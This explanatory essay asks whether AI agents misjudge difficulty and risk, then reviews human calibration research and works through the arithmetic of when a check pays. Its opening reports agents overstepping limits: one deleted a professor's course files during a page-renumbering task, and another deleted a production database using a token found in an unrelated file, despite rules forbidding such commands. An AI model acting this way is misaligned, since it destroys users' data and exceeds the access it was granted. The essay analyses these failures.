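# Misjudged difficulty as a cause of overconfidence and error in AI agents

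## Task difficulty, confidence and risk in an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or fill in forms. Each action rests on some estimate, stated or not, of how likely it is to work and what happens if it goes wrong. Psychologists have studied such estimates in people since the 1970s and have found that they go wrong in fairly regular ways. Researchers now study similar questions in agents, partly because agents have begun to do real damage during very small tasks.

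### Two deletions

In early November 2026 William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's model Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had left a message admitting that it had deleted the final syllabus for his autumn course and his class notes from 2023. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), Claude had found one wrong page reference, between pages 484 and 485, and had not made the edits. Baude later recovered all the files through Dropbox.

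Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that Claude told Baude about the deletion before he had noticed it, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. It also reports that when someone online asked what instruction he had given, Baude answered that it was simply to update the page numbers in old class notes. Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026) points out that the model version and the interface it used to access the files are not public, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions wider than anyone intended.

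The second case is larger and better documented. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the loss of the company's database to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes a coding agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers depended on. The deletion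 took one command and nine seconds, with no confirmation prompt.

Railway's own account matches most of this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, whereas a volume deleted through the website could be restored within 48 hours. The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane, writing about a day after the event, believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, and restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway has since recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that Crane confirmed the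 recovery.

Both stories can be read as cases of an agent mistaking a dangerous step for a safe one. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the PocketOS deletion to the agent's misinterpreting a routine task. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote "I didn't verify" and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

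That may be what happened, but the confession is weak evidence for it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. The model wrote its explanation after the deletion, in response to an angry question. It could plausibly have written the same confession whether or not it had estimated the risk before running the command. Claude's apology to Baude for its "carelessness", which appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, is weak evidence for the same reason.

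Other causes can produce the same damage. Fortune (2026) describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, whose coding agent destroyed a live website and a database with years of course data. The root cause was a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish real systems from ones that were safe to delete. Cross relays an unverified report from September 2026 in which an agent, told to touch only a test copy, deleted some 48,000 original files because a Windows directory junction (a link that makes one folder appear inside another) obscured which files were originals. In cases like these, any estimate the agent made of the risk was certainly wrong, but it may have been reasonable given what the agent could see. That is a different fault from ignoring a visible warning.

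An agent can also estimate a risk correctly and still act carelessly. Crane's project rules forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, so the agent may have rated the danger accurately and gone ahead anyway. Harm can also come from bad luck, since an agent that knowingly accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk will still do damage about once in a thousand times. Newspapers do not report the page renumberings that went fine, so nobody can work out a failure rate from the ones that went wrong. To show that an agent misjudged a risk, an investigator would need an estimate recorded before the action and a count of how often actions of that kind do harm, and neither is available for either incident.

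### Where a judgment of difficulty enters a run

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that finds commands in that text, executes them, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then generates its next command, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it. One such attempt, from first step to last, is called a run. Executing commands automatically matters for safety because an agent's wrong command may take effect before anyone reads it, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

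An agent's judgment of difficulty affects a run at four points. The first is when it decides whether to accept the task, decline it, or ask for a clearer brief. Underestimating the difficulty leads it to accept work it will fail, while overestimating it leads it to decline work it could have done. An agent is very unlikely to refuse a job like updating page numbers.

An agent's judgment of difficulty also affects how much effort it spends, including how long it reasons, how many files it opens and whether it reads the manual. The PocketOS agent listed among its own failings that it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes behave across environments. Skipping the documentation is sensible when a step really is trivial, and an agent that studied a manual before every command would be very slow.

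Before taking a step, an agent can list the files that a command would touch, try the command on a copy, or ask the user. Each of these takes effort, and questions are the most burdensome, because a user who has to approve every action gains little by delegating the work. So the agent has to choose when to check or ask, and it can only do that by judging which steps are likely to go wrong.

At the end of a run, the agent reports to the user whether the task is done. If it overestimates its own success, it reports a failed task as finished. According to the published accounts of Baude's case, the final report was the part Claude got right. It reported the deletion and said that the edits were not done.

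These judgments affect one another. An agent that assumes a task is simple puts little effort into it, so it never opens the file or reads the page that would have shown the task was harder than it looked. The agent can therefore keep its wrong first impression for the whole run.

### Difficulty, confidence and calibration

The actual difficulty of a task is how often a given person or model fails at it, so it depends on who attempts the task. One model may fail at a job in three runs out of ten and another hardly ever. Perceived difficulty is how hard the person or model judges the task to be, which an observer can infer from statements or behaviour. Statements and behaviour may conflict, as when an agent calls a database migration delicate and then runs it without a single check. In that case, its behaviour better predicts what will happen.

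Confidence is the probability of being right, or of succeeding, that a person or model states. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success: of all the claims made at 80%, 80% come true. The simplest summary of a failure of calibration is a difference of two averages:

overconfidence = mean confidence − success rate

If an agent attempts ten tasks, states 80% confidence on each, and succeeds at six, its overconfidence is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. A negative value would mean underconfidence.

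Another agent might also succeed at six of the same ten tasks, but with varying confidence. It states 90% confidence on five tasks and succeeds at four of them, then states 70% on the other five and succeeds at two. Its mean confidence is again 80%, and its overconfidence is again 0.20. But its confidence is more informative than a uniform 80%, because it succeeded more often on the tasks where it was more confident. The ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures is called discrimination, and it does not depend on the average level of confidence.

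Subtracting 20 points from the confidence of the agent that always reports 80% makes it perfectly calibrated on these tasks, but its confidence is still useless for deciding which of them deserve a second look. The same correction leaves the agent with two levels reporting 70% where it succeeds 80% of the time and 50% where it succeeds 40% of the time. Its average overconfidence is now zero, but only because the errors at the two levels cancel. Averages over mixed tasks can hide such errors, particularly if agents share the human tendency to be most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

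### Risk, and when a check pays

None of these quantities measures risk. Difficulty concerns whether an attempt will succeed, while risk combines the probability that an action does harm with how bad the harm would be. The PocketOS deletion shows that an easy task can be risky. The command was easy to carry out and did exactly what its wording said. If Crane had asked the agent beforehand how likely the command was to delete the volume, 99% would have been an excellent forecast, and the formula for overconfidence would have shown none. A task can also be hard but carry almost no risk, as when an agent spends all night failing to prove a theorem in a scratch file.

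One could try to fold risk into difficulty by counting a run as successful only if it leaves everything else intact. Baude's page renumbering then becomes a failure twice over. But a failure rate still gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a lost database, so the size of the harm has to enter separately. (The two do touch in practice. A hard job offers more chances to blunder, and an obstacle such as a credential mismatch invites improvisation.)

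Whether a check is worth making also depends on the size of the harm it would prevent. Let p be the probability that an action does harm, L the size of that harm, and c the time or other resources used by a check that would reliably prevent it, measured in the same units as L. The expected loss from acting without the check is p × L, so the check is worth making when p × L is greater than c.

Suppose an action has a 0.002 probability of causing a loss of 1,000 units, and a check that would prevent the loss uses 1 unit. The expected loss without the check is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units, so the check is worthwhile. An agent that estimates the probability at 0.0005 expects a loss of only 0.5 units and skips the check. The agent reasons correctly from its estimate, and its only error is the estimate itself, which is below the break-even probability of 0.001 when the true probability is above it.

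Anyone who watches a few of these actions will probably see no harm, since 499 out of 500 do none. Over 1,000 such actions, if they are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%, while the agent's own estimate would imply about 39%. On average there are two harms, which cost 2,000 in total, while checking every action would have cost 1,000. After 500 unchecked actions there is still a 37% chance that none has done harm, and an agent or a user could take that record as proof that checks are a waste.

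With these probabilities, the wrong estimate changes the decision only when the harm costs between 500 and 2,000. If the harm cost 400, skipping the check would be right on either figure, and if it cost 100,000, even the agent with the low estimate would check. The check may also miss some harms. In the original example, a check that catches half of them saves 1 on average, which is what it costs. If the actions share a hidden cause of harm, such as one token with too much access, the harms will tend to occur together. The average stays at two per thousand actions, but a run of actions is more likely to finish without any harm.

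An agent can also estimate the probability correctly but misjudge the harm. If it puts the harm at 250, it gets the same expected loss of 0.5 and skips the same check. People who want to make agents safer can leave the agent's estimates alone and reduce the harm a mistake does. Dropbox did that for Baude. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has done it too, by making every deletion reversible for 48 hours, however it is requested.

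The fourfold underestimate in the example is invented, and experiments are needed to show whether real agents make similar errors. If agents overestimate risk as often as they underestimate it, they will waste some checks and let some harms through, and better estimates would help a little everywhere. It would be more serious if agents systematically underestimated the risk of actions that look routine, meaning those whose wording or setting gives no sign of danger, whether or not they are dangerous. People delegate these actions most readily and supervise them least, and agents carry them out in enormous numbers.

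## How people judge easy and hard tasks

Most of what psychologists know about misjudged difficulty comes from quizzes. Participants answer questions and state how likely each answer is to be right, and the experimenter compares these probabilities with the share of right answers. *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1977) is the usual source for the hard–easy effect.

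### The quiz experiments

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews experiments on how well people judge their chances of being right. Participants typically choose between two answers to a question, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. They then give the probability that their answer is correct, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty).

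Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, participants looked at small sketches and said whether a European or an Asian child had drawn them. In the other, they used stock market charts to predict whether each stock would be up or down three weeks later. Their accuracy was close to chance, at 53% on the drawings and 47% on the stocks, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

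A little knowledge improved both people's accuracy and the calibration of their confidence. One group studied ten samples of handwriting labelled as European or American and then classified 71% of a new set correctly. A second group studied samples without labels and scored 51%, and its confidence was much less well calibrated.

The hard–easy effect appeared in general-knowledge quizzes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave a long quiz to 50 doctoral students in psychology, then sorted the questions by how many students answered them correctly and the students by how many questions they got right. The best students were substantially underconfident on the easiest questions, and the weakest were substantially overconfident on the hardest. To check whether mixing easy and hard questions in one quiz had produced this, the experimenters also gave a hard test to 48 new people and an easy test to 45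 others. The results were essentially the same.

Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Participants were therefore overconfident by at least 22 percentage points where they got 43% right, and underconfident by at least 6 where they got 92% right. Mean confidence and the share of right answers had a correlation of 0.91, so people could tell hard tests from easy ones, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough to match the difference.

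Expertise in the subject did not improve calibration when the questions were equally hard. Psychology students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things, got 76% right on both sets, and were no better calibrated on the psychology questions.

Sorting questions into easy and hard by the participants' own answers is flawed. A question that attracts lucky guesses is classed as easy with a success rate that is too high, which makes people's stated confidence look too low. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) avoided this in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* by fixing the difficulty beforehand. Their 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. Each question compares two numbers, such as two populations, and should be easier when those numbers are far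 apart. They therefore divided the larger number by the smaller and classed the 250 questions with the largest ratios as easy.

Participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones, so the two sets differed in difficulty as intended. The hard–easy effect still appeared. Over the whole test, 11 of the 12 participants without special training were overconfident, but on the easy half, 10 of the same 12 were underconfident.

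Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also measured how far confidence follows difficulty:

sensitivity = (mean confidence on easy questions − mean confidence on hard questions) / (success rate on easy questions − success rate on hard questions)

A value of 1 means that confidence changes as much as success does. The untrained participants averaged 0.37, so the gap of about 24 points in success between the two halves corresponds to a gap of about 9 points in confidence.

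Eight other participants, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, knew the research on overconfidence. Their sensitivity averaged 0.60, better than the untrained group's but far from 1. All eight were underconfident, apparently because they were so determined not to be overconfident. Fifteen people who had earlier practised with feedback on their calibration had the best calibration of the three groups, but their sensitivity was only 0.30. Practice seems to have lowered their confidence on all questions without making it more responsive to the particular question.

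The experimenters' own explanation for this is introspective, and I think most people would recognise it.

A question feels hard when a person is unsure of the answer, so the feeling of difficulty gives them no separate information for correcting how sure they are.

A group is neither over- nor underconfident at some level of difficulty between hard and easy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff recalled that their 1977 paper had put this level at about 80% correct answers. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, cite the same paper for about 75%, and argue that the ends of the confidence scale and measurement errors produce most of the hard-easy effect. In the 1980 data, the level was 78% for the untrained participants and 58% for the experts.

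The hard–easy effect is the tendency of people to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. An agent that overrated its chances on a job that was easy for it would not fit this pattern. To explain a botched page renumbering by a human-style bias, one would have to show that the job was harder than it looked or point to a different bias.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

People also use "overconfidence" for several different errors. Moore and Healy separate three in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). A student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she believes she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is excessive certainty about a fact or a number, whether or not the number is flattering. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains a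 value such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true value less than half the time.

Mean confidence minus the success rate measures overestimation, which is people thinking they did better than they did. But on a single question with two possible answers, being too sure of having answered correctly also means being too sure of a fact, which is overprecision, so the measure can't separate the two. Moore and Healy therefore asked people about their scores on whole quizzes, where someone can be far too sure of having done badly and so show overprecision without overestimation.

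The 82 participants each took 18 quizzes of ten questions, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, they assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this again after the quiz, before seeing the answers. They earned money for accurate forecasts as well as for good scores, so honest estimates paid best.

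The table gives participants' average judgments after each quiz. Overplacement is the margin by which they believed they had beaten the other person, minus the actual margin.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On easy quizzes, people underestimated their own scores but overestimated how far they had beaten others. On hard quizzes, both errors reversed. Moore and Healy derive these patterns from the single assumption that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well.

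Someone who has just finished a quiz has an expectation from before it and a rough impression of how it went. A sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimate of own score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the impression is less reliable. The estimate of someone else's score has the same form but uses a larger weight, v, on the prior expectation, because one's own impression is a poor guide to how a stranger did.

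Suppose everyone expects to score 5, w is 0.1 and v is 0.4. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9, a participant whose impression is accurate estimates her own score at 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6 and another person's at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4. She underestimates her own score by 0.4 points and believes she is 1.2 points ahead of someone who did equally well. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, the same calculation gives 1.4 for herself and 2.6 for the other person, so she overestimates her own score by 0.4 points and believes she is 1.2 points behind.

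The data fit this account fairly well. After allowing for prior expectations and the difficulty of the quiz, each extra point a participant scored raised their estimate of their own score by 0.86 points and their estimate of the other person's score by only 0.31. Participants saw the correct answers and both scores after every round, yet they did not steadily get better at estimating their own scores over 18 rounds. Moore and Healy's theory would predict this lack of steady improvement, because people who already make reasonable use of poor information have little to correct.

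The theory explains little about overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants gave ranges they thought were about 90% likely to contain the actual score, but the ranges contained it 73% of the time. Before the quiz, when participants knew least, the ranges contained it only 55% of the time.

In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) found the same reversals in a very different task. They analysed the answers of 183 people who had guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 40 pounds for one group and within 3 pounds for the other. Participants knew the margin because they had to repeat it before starting.

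Participants underestimated their scores by 1.93 points out of ten when the margin for a correct answer was generous, and overestimated them by 1.35 when it was strict. Overplacement went the other way, at +0.38 with the generous margin and −0.29 with the strict one. The experimenters changed only the margin, so neither the subject matter nor the choice of questions can explain the difference.

A person's claim to be better than others at a task is therefore poor evidence that they overestimate their chances of success. For example, Moore and Healy note that beginning drivers, for whom driving is hard, think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better.

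### Deciding whether to go on

In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) tied people's judgments of their own performance to a decision that could lose them money, whereas misjudging a quiz score usually has little consequence. Their 410 participants, in Paris and Montreal, solved anagrams at up to three levels. The first level had nine rounds of six fairly easy anagrams, and a player needed 36 correct answers to pass.

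A player who passed could stop with €10 or go on to a middle level, where success was worth €14 and failure €4. A player who passed the middle level could stop again or try a high level, where success was worth €26 and failure €11. If the middle level were the last, going on to it would raise a player's expected winnings only if the chance of success was above 60%. The option to try for €26 lowers that threshold somewhat.

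Players were underconfident on the first level, as expected on an easy task, with 87% passing and a mean confidence of 77%. Of the 357 players who passed, 275 went on to the middle level, and 85 of those (31%) succeeded.

The experimenters assigned some players to a path where the difficulty rose sharply at the middle level, and others to a path where it rose gently there. Players who went on were no less confident on the steep path, though a smaller share of them passed. On the steep path they gave themselves a 60% chance of passing the middle level, and 31% passed. On the gentle path they gave themselves a 56% chance, and 43% passed.

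Stated confidence also failed to separate strong players from weak ones. Among those who went on, about 47% of the fastest third of players passed the middle level, compared with about 9% of the slowest third, but confidence stated after deciding to go on did not differ significantly between these groups. Some players may have been justifying a choice they had already made. After four rounds, the slower players had been less confident than the faster ones, but they regained their confidence as they narrowly passed the first level.

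In a regression in the same paper that held other measures of performance constant, each additional round a player needed to reach 36 anagrams was associated with about 2 points more confidence in passing the middle level, but a success rate about 11 points lower. Slow players seem to have taken their eventual pass as a good sign and missed the warning in how long it took.

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues estimate that 36% of the players who went on were overconfident enough to make the wrong choice. Going on was the better option given their stated confidence, but stopping was better given their real chances. Of these players, 91% failed, compared with 52% of those for whom going on was the better option by both measures. This gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers calculated the "real chances" from the results of these same players. The raw figures of 31% success and nearly 60%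 confidence do not depend on that calculation.

These players misjudged the middle level before attempting it, whereas Moore and Healy's theory is about people judging work they have finished. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues propose that doubt distorts estimates made beforehand. People who expect to succeed think of how they might fail and lower their estimate, and people who expect to fail do the reverse. The fastest third of players had a 98% success rate at the first level but a confidence of 79%, while the slowest third had a 1% success rate at the high level but a confidence of 34%. Doubt would explain both gaps, but so would anything else that moves extreme estimates toward the middle.

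### Errors in routine work

In all these experiments, researchers asked participants for an estimate. Nobody asks people how likely they are to lock the front door correctly, and they may never estimate it themselves. Researchers who study errors in familiar work therefore look more at what people do and how long they keep checking than at what they say about their chances.

In his 1990 book *Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason distinguishes slips, in which the plan is fine but the person does something else, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. A driver who means to stop at a shop on the way home but drives straight home has made a slip.

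Reason argues that practised actions run with very little attention and need it mainly where today's plan departs from the usual one. If the driver is thinking about something else when he reaches the turning for the shop, he drives home out of habit. Slips are therefore errors of skilled people, since a learner who has to think about every step has no habit strong enough to override the plan.

Much of the evidence on slips comes from diaries. In one of Reason's earlier studies, 35 volunteers wrote down 433 slips over two weeks. Diaries are good at showing what slips look like, but they can't give an error rate because they omit slips the writer didn't notice and don't record how many ordinary actions went right.

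People can also end a search too soon out of habit. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had observers look for tools among other objects, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer, and observers came to give it very quickly.

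In 2007, however, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let observers correct their previous response, and the extra misses of rare targets largely disappeared. Many observers had evidently seen the target but pressed the usual key anyway, which is a slip in Reason's sense. When Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe also allowed corrections in a more difficult baggage search in 2009, observers still missed many rare targets. Some misses therefore come from pressing the wrong key, and others from ending the search too early.

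People also stop thinking when an answer feels right. In *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook asked participants to give the first answer to a reasoning problem that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. The more right the answer felt, the less time participants spent reconsidering and the less often they changed it. Answers that had come to mind quickly felt more right.

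Pooled evidence does not support the further suggestion that making a problem feel less fluent would make people think harder. In a well-known 2007 experiment with forty students, those who read trick questions in a hard-to-read font did better. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found no such benefit. This counts against the idea that any small feeling of difficulty will make people check their answers. It does not contradict Thompson's finding, which concerns how easily the answer comes to mind, not how easily the question reads.

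Rare harms raise a separate problem because a person can do something many times without encountering one. People often overestimate rare dangers when researchers ask about them by name. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated their risk of dying in the coming year or of being injured in a terrorist attack. People who learn the odds from their own experience tend to underestimate them.

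For *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others learned about them by pressing buttons to draw as many sample outcomes as they liked before making their actual choice. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had drawn samples.

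The students had typically drawn only about 15 samples, seven or eight from each option. Seven draws from that gamble include no loss 48% of the time. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such unlucky samples explain most of the result, and that the students had chosen sensibly given what they had seen. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed that people choose differently from description than from experience, but the difference is much smaller when both options are risky.

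Hertwig's students misjudged the risk, or at least acted as if they had, and better information would have helped them. The quiz participants and the anagram players also made wrong estimates. The driver who forgot the milk made no estimate, and even a driver who could perfectly judge his chances of remembering the shop could make the same slip.

Wolfe's observers stopped searching too soon, but they may have known the odds very well. When one image in a hundred contains a tool, 99% confidence that the next image is clear is well calibrated, even though it encourages the observer to stop looking. The feeling of rightness can involve both a wrong judgment and a search that ends too early. It is a judgment of whether an answer is correct, and when it is too favourable, the person skips the second look that might have corrected the answer.

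## Why tasks that are easy and tasks that look easy give opposite results

The people in the quiz experiments were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. If agents do the same, they may be too cautious about tasks that are easy and overconfident about hard tasks that look easy. The same estimate of success can be too low for the first kind of task and too high for the second.

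The opposite results come from regression to the mean. Cases that are extreme on one measure are usually less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. Students with the top marks in one exam mostly do a little worse in the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. Likewise, students with the top marks in the second exam mostly did a little worse in the first. Both patterns can appear even if the students didn't change between the exams.

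### The same estimates, grouped two ways

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 55% success rate. The agent's impression of whether a task is easy or hard is right 80% of the time. A hard task that looks easy fails as often as any other hard task.

Out of 1,000 tasks, 500 look easy. Of these, 400 are easy and 100 are hard. The agent succeeds on 380 of the easy ones and 55 of the hard ones, so its success rate on tasks that look easy is 435 out of 500, or 87%. The same calculation gives 63% for the 500 tasks that look hard.

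Two agents can have these same impressions and success rates but state different confidence. The face-value agent trusts its impressions, stating 95% confidence when a task looks easy and 55% when it looks hard. The calibrated agent has learned from past results how often its impressions are wrong, so it states 87% and 63% instead. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points.

| Tasks that | Success rate | Face-value agent: mean confidence | Over-confidence | Calibrated agent: mean confidence | Over-confidence |
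|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| look easy | 87% | 95% | +8 | 87% | 0 |
| look hard | 63% | 55% | −8 | 63% | 0 |
| are easy | 95% | 87% | −8 | 82% | −13 |
| are hard | 55% | 63% | +8 | 68% | +13 |

The face-value agent is 8 points overconfident on tasks that look easy because 100 of them are hard, which lowers its success rate. It is 8 points underconfident on tasks that are easy because 100 of them look hard, which lowers its mean confidence.

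The calibrated agent has nothing to correct, since it succeeds at 87% of the tasks where it states 87% confidence and 63% of those where it states 63%. Yet it shows a larger hard–easy effect than the face-value agent. It can't remove this effect, because to match its success rates on both the easy and the hard tasks, it would have to state about 108% confidence whenever a task looked easy.

A researcher who groups the tasks by actual difficulty uses information that the agent didn't have. Moore and Healy similarly point out that a sensible estimate of a quiz score looks too moderate to someone who already knows the true score.

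A low score on the sensitivity measure from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment therefore needn't reflect any fault in how people use what they know. The measure divides the gap in confidence between easy and hard questions by the gap in success, and the ideal score is 1. Untrained participants averaged 0.37, but the calibrated agent in the example would score only 0.36. The two scores are this close only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

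Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, found this reversal in real data. At the time, psychologists had two findings that seemed contradictory. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions compared people's probability estimates with the objective probabilities and found the estimates too moderate. Researchers studying calibration counted how often answers were right at each stated probability and found the estimates too extreme. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They also produced both results with a model in which random error alters people's true judgments before they report them.

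Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence this way seem to use the word quite differently from the psychologists who first tried to explain it. The example shows one such difference. The face-value agent's estimates are too extreme, but its mean confidence and its success rate over all tasks are both 75%. Random error of this kind can explain why confidence is too high in one group of tasks and too low in another, but not why someone would be too confident on average over all the tasks they normally meet.

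### What follows for routine-looking actions

The hard–easy effect is a pattern across tasks grouped by how hard they are, not how hard they look, so it doesn't show whether agents underestimate the risk of actions that look routine. The face-value agent and the calibrated agent both show the effect, but only the face-value agent is overconfident on tasks that look easy.

An agent can also be overconfident on tasks that look easy without showing the hard–easy effect. Suppose it states 100% confidence when a task looks easy and 33% when it looks hard. It is then about 8 points underconfident on both easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't show the effect, but it is 13 points overconfident on tasks that look easy. Testing an agent for the hard–easy effect therefore doesn't show whether it is overconfident about actions that look routine.

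The same arithmetic applies to the probability of harm. A researcher would have to group actions by how they look and compare the agent's estimates with how often the actions in each group did harm.

Reports of failures are misleading for a similar reason. In the example, 65 of the 500 tasks that look easy fail, and 45 of those failures are on hard tasks. Someone who investigated only the failures would find that the agent had mistaken a hard task for an easy one in 69% of cases. That would be true even of the calibrated agent. On the 100 hard tasks that look easy, its stated confidence is 87% but it succeeds 55% of the time, a gap of 32 points. Lowering its confidence on everything that looks easy would make it more underconfident on the other 400, where it already states 87% and succeeds 95% of the time. The agent needs a better way to tell hard tasks from easy ones, such as opening the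 file before editing it.

### How the choice of questions creates overconfidence

The calibrated agent's 87% confidence on tasks that look easy is right only for the mix of tasks it learned from. If four in five tasks on a test are hard, half of the ones that look easy are actually hard. The agent then succeeds on only 75% of the tasks that look easy, but still states 87%. Over the whole test, it is about 8 points overconfident, solely because the mix of tasks changed.

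Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that psychologists had been giving participants questions that looked easier than they were. In their theory, people asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first try to remember the answer. If they can't, they look for a cue, such as whether only one of the cities has a team in the top German football league. In pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants where only one had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident.

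That confidence is well calibrated for pairs of cities picked at random. But quiz writers like questions on which the obvious cue fails. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Rome is, but almost everyone picks New York. A quiz with many such questions will make people look overconfident even if their cues work well in ordinary life.

To test this, the researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the second, the researchers drew 25 West German cities at random and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' mean confidence was 66.7%, but they got 52.9% right. On the city questions, their mean confidence was 70.8% and they got 71.7% right, so they were not overconfident.

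Subject matter doesn't explain the different results, because the students were also overconfident on 50 city questions that the researchers picked to be as difficult as the general-knowledge ones. This result is weaker evidence for the theory about cues, because picking out hard questions makes even the calibrated agent look overconfident.

The students also estimated how many questions they had got right in each block of 50. On the general-knowledge questions, they underestimated their scores by only about one on average, although their confidence in single answers was nearly 14 percentage points too high. On the city questions, they underestimated their scores by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that people base estimates of a total on their experience of other quizzes, which are usually tricky. If the students had simply wanted to think well of themselves, they would have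 overestimated their totals as well as their confidence in single answers.

A second experiment with 97 new students and a fresh draw of 21 cities gave similar results, with overconfidence of 15.4 points on the general-knowledge questions and 2.8 on the city questions. The small difference from the first experiment isn't surprising. With 25 cities, each city appears in 24 of the 300 pairs, so a wrong idea about one city can cause many wrong answers.

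*Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) gives an extreme example of such linked answers. An urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin to toss a hundred times, and you have to say beforehand how confident you are that each toss will land heads. The sensible answer is 60% for every toss, but either all the tosses will land heads or none will, so you will look badly calibrated even though you made no mistake.

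Dorst concludes that researchers should first work out how far a rational person would depart from perfect calibration on a given test, then compare people's results with that. In the worked example, an agent that makes the best use of its impressions shows a hard–easy effect of 13 points each way. The face-value agent's effect is smaller, at 8 points, only because it trusts appearances too much.

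### How much of the hard–easy effect is left

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that randomly chosen questions are easier than the usual quiz questions, so the hard–easy effect alone could explain why overconfidence disappeared. They tested people on hard, randomly chosen questions about American states, with success rates from 49% to 68%, and found that people were overconfident again.

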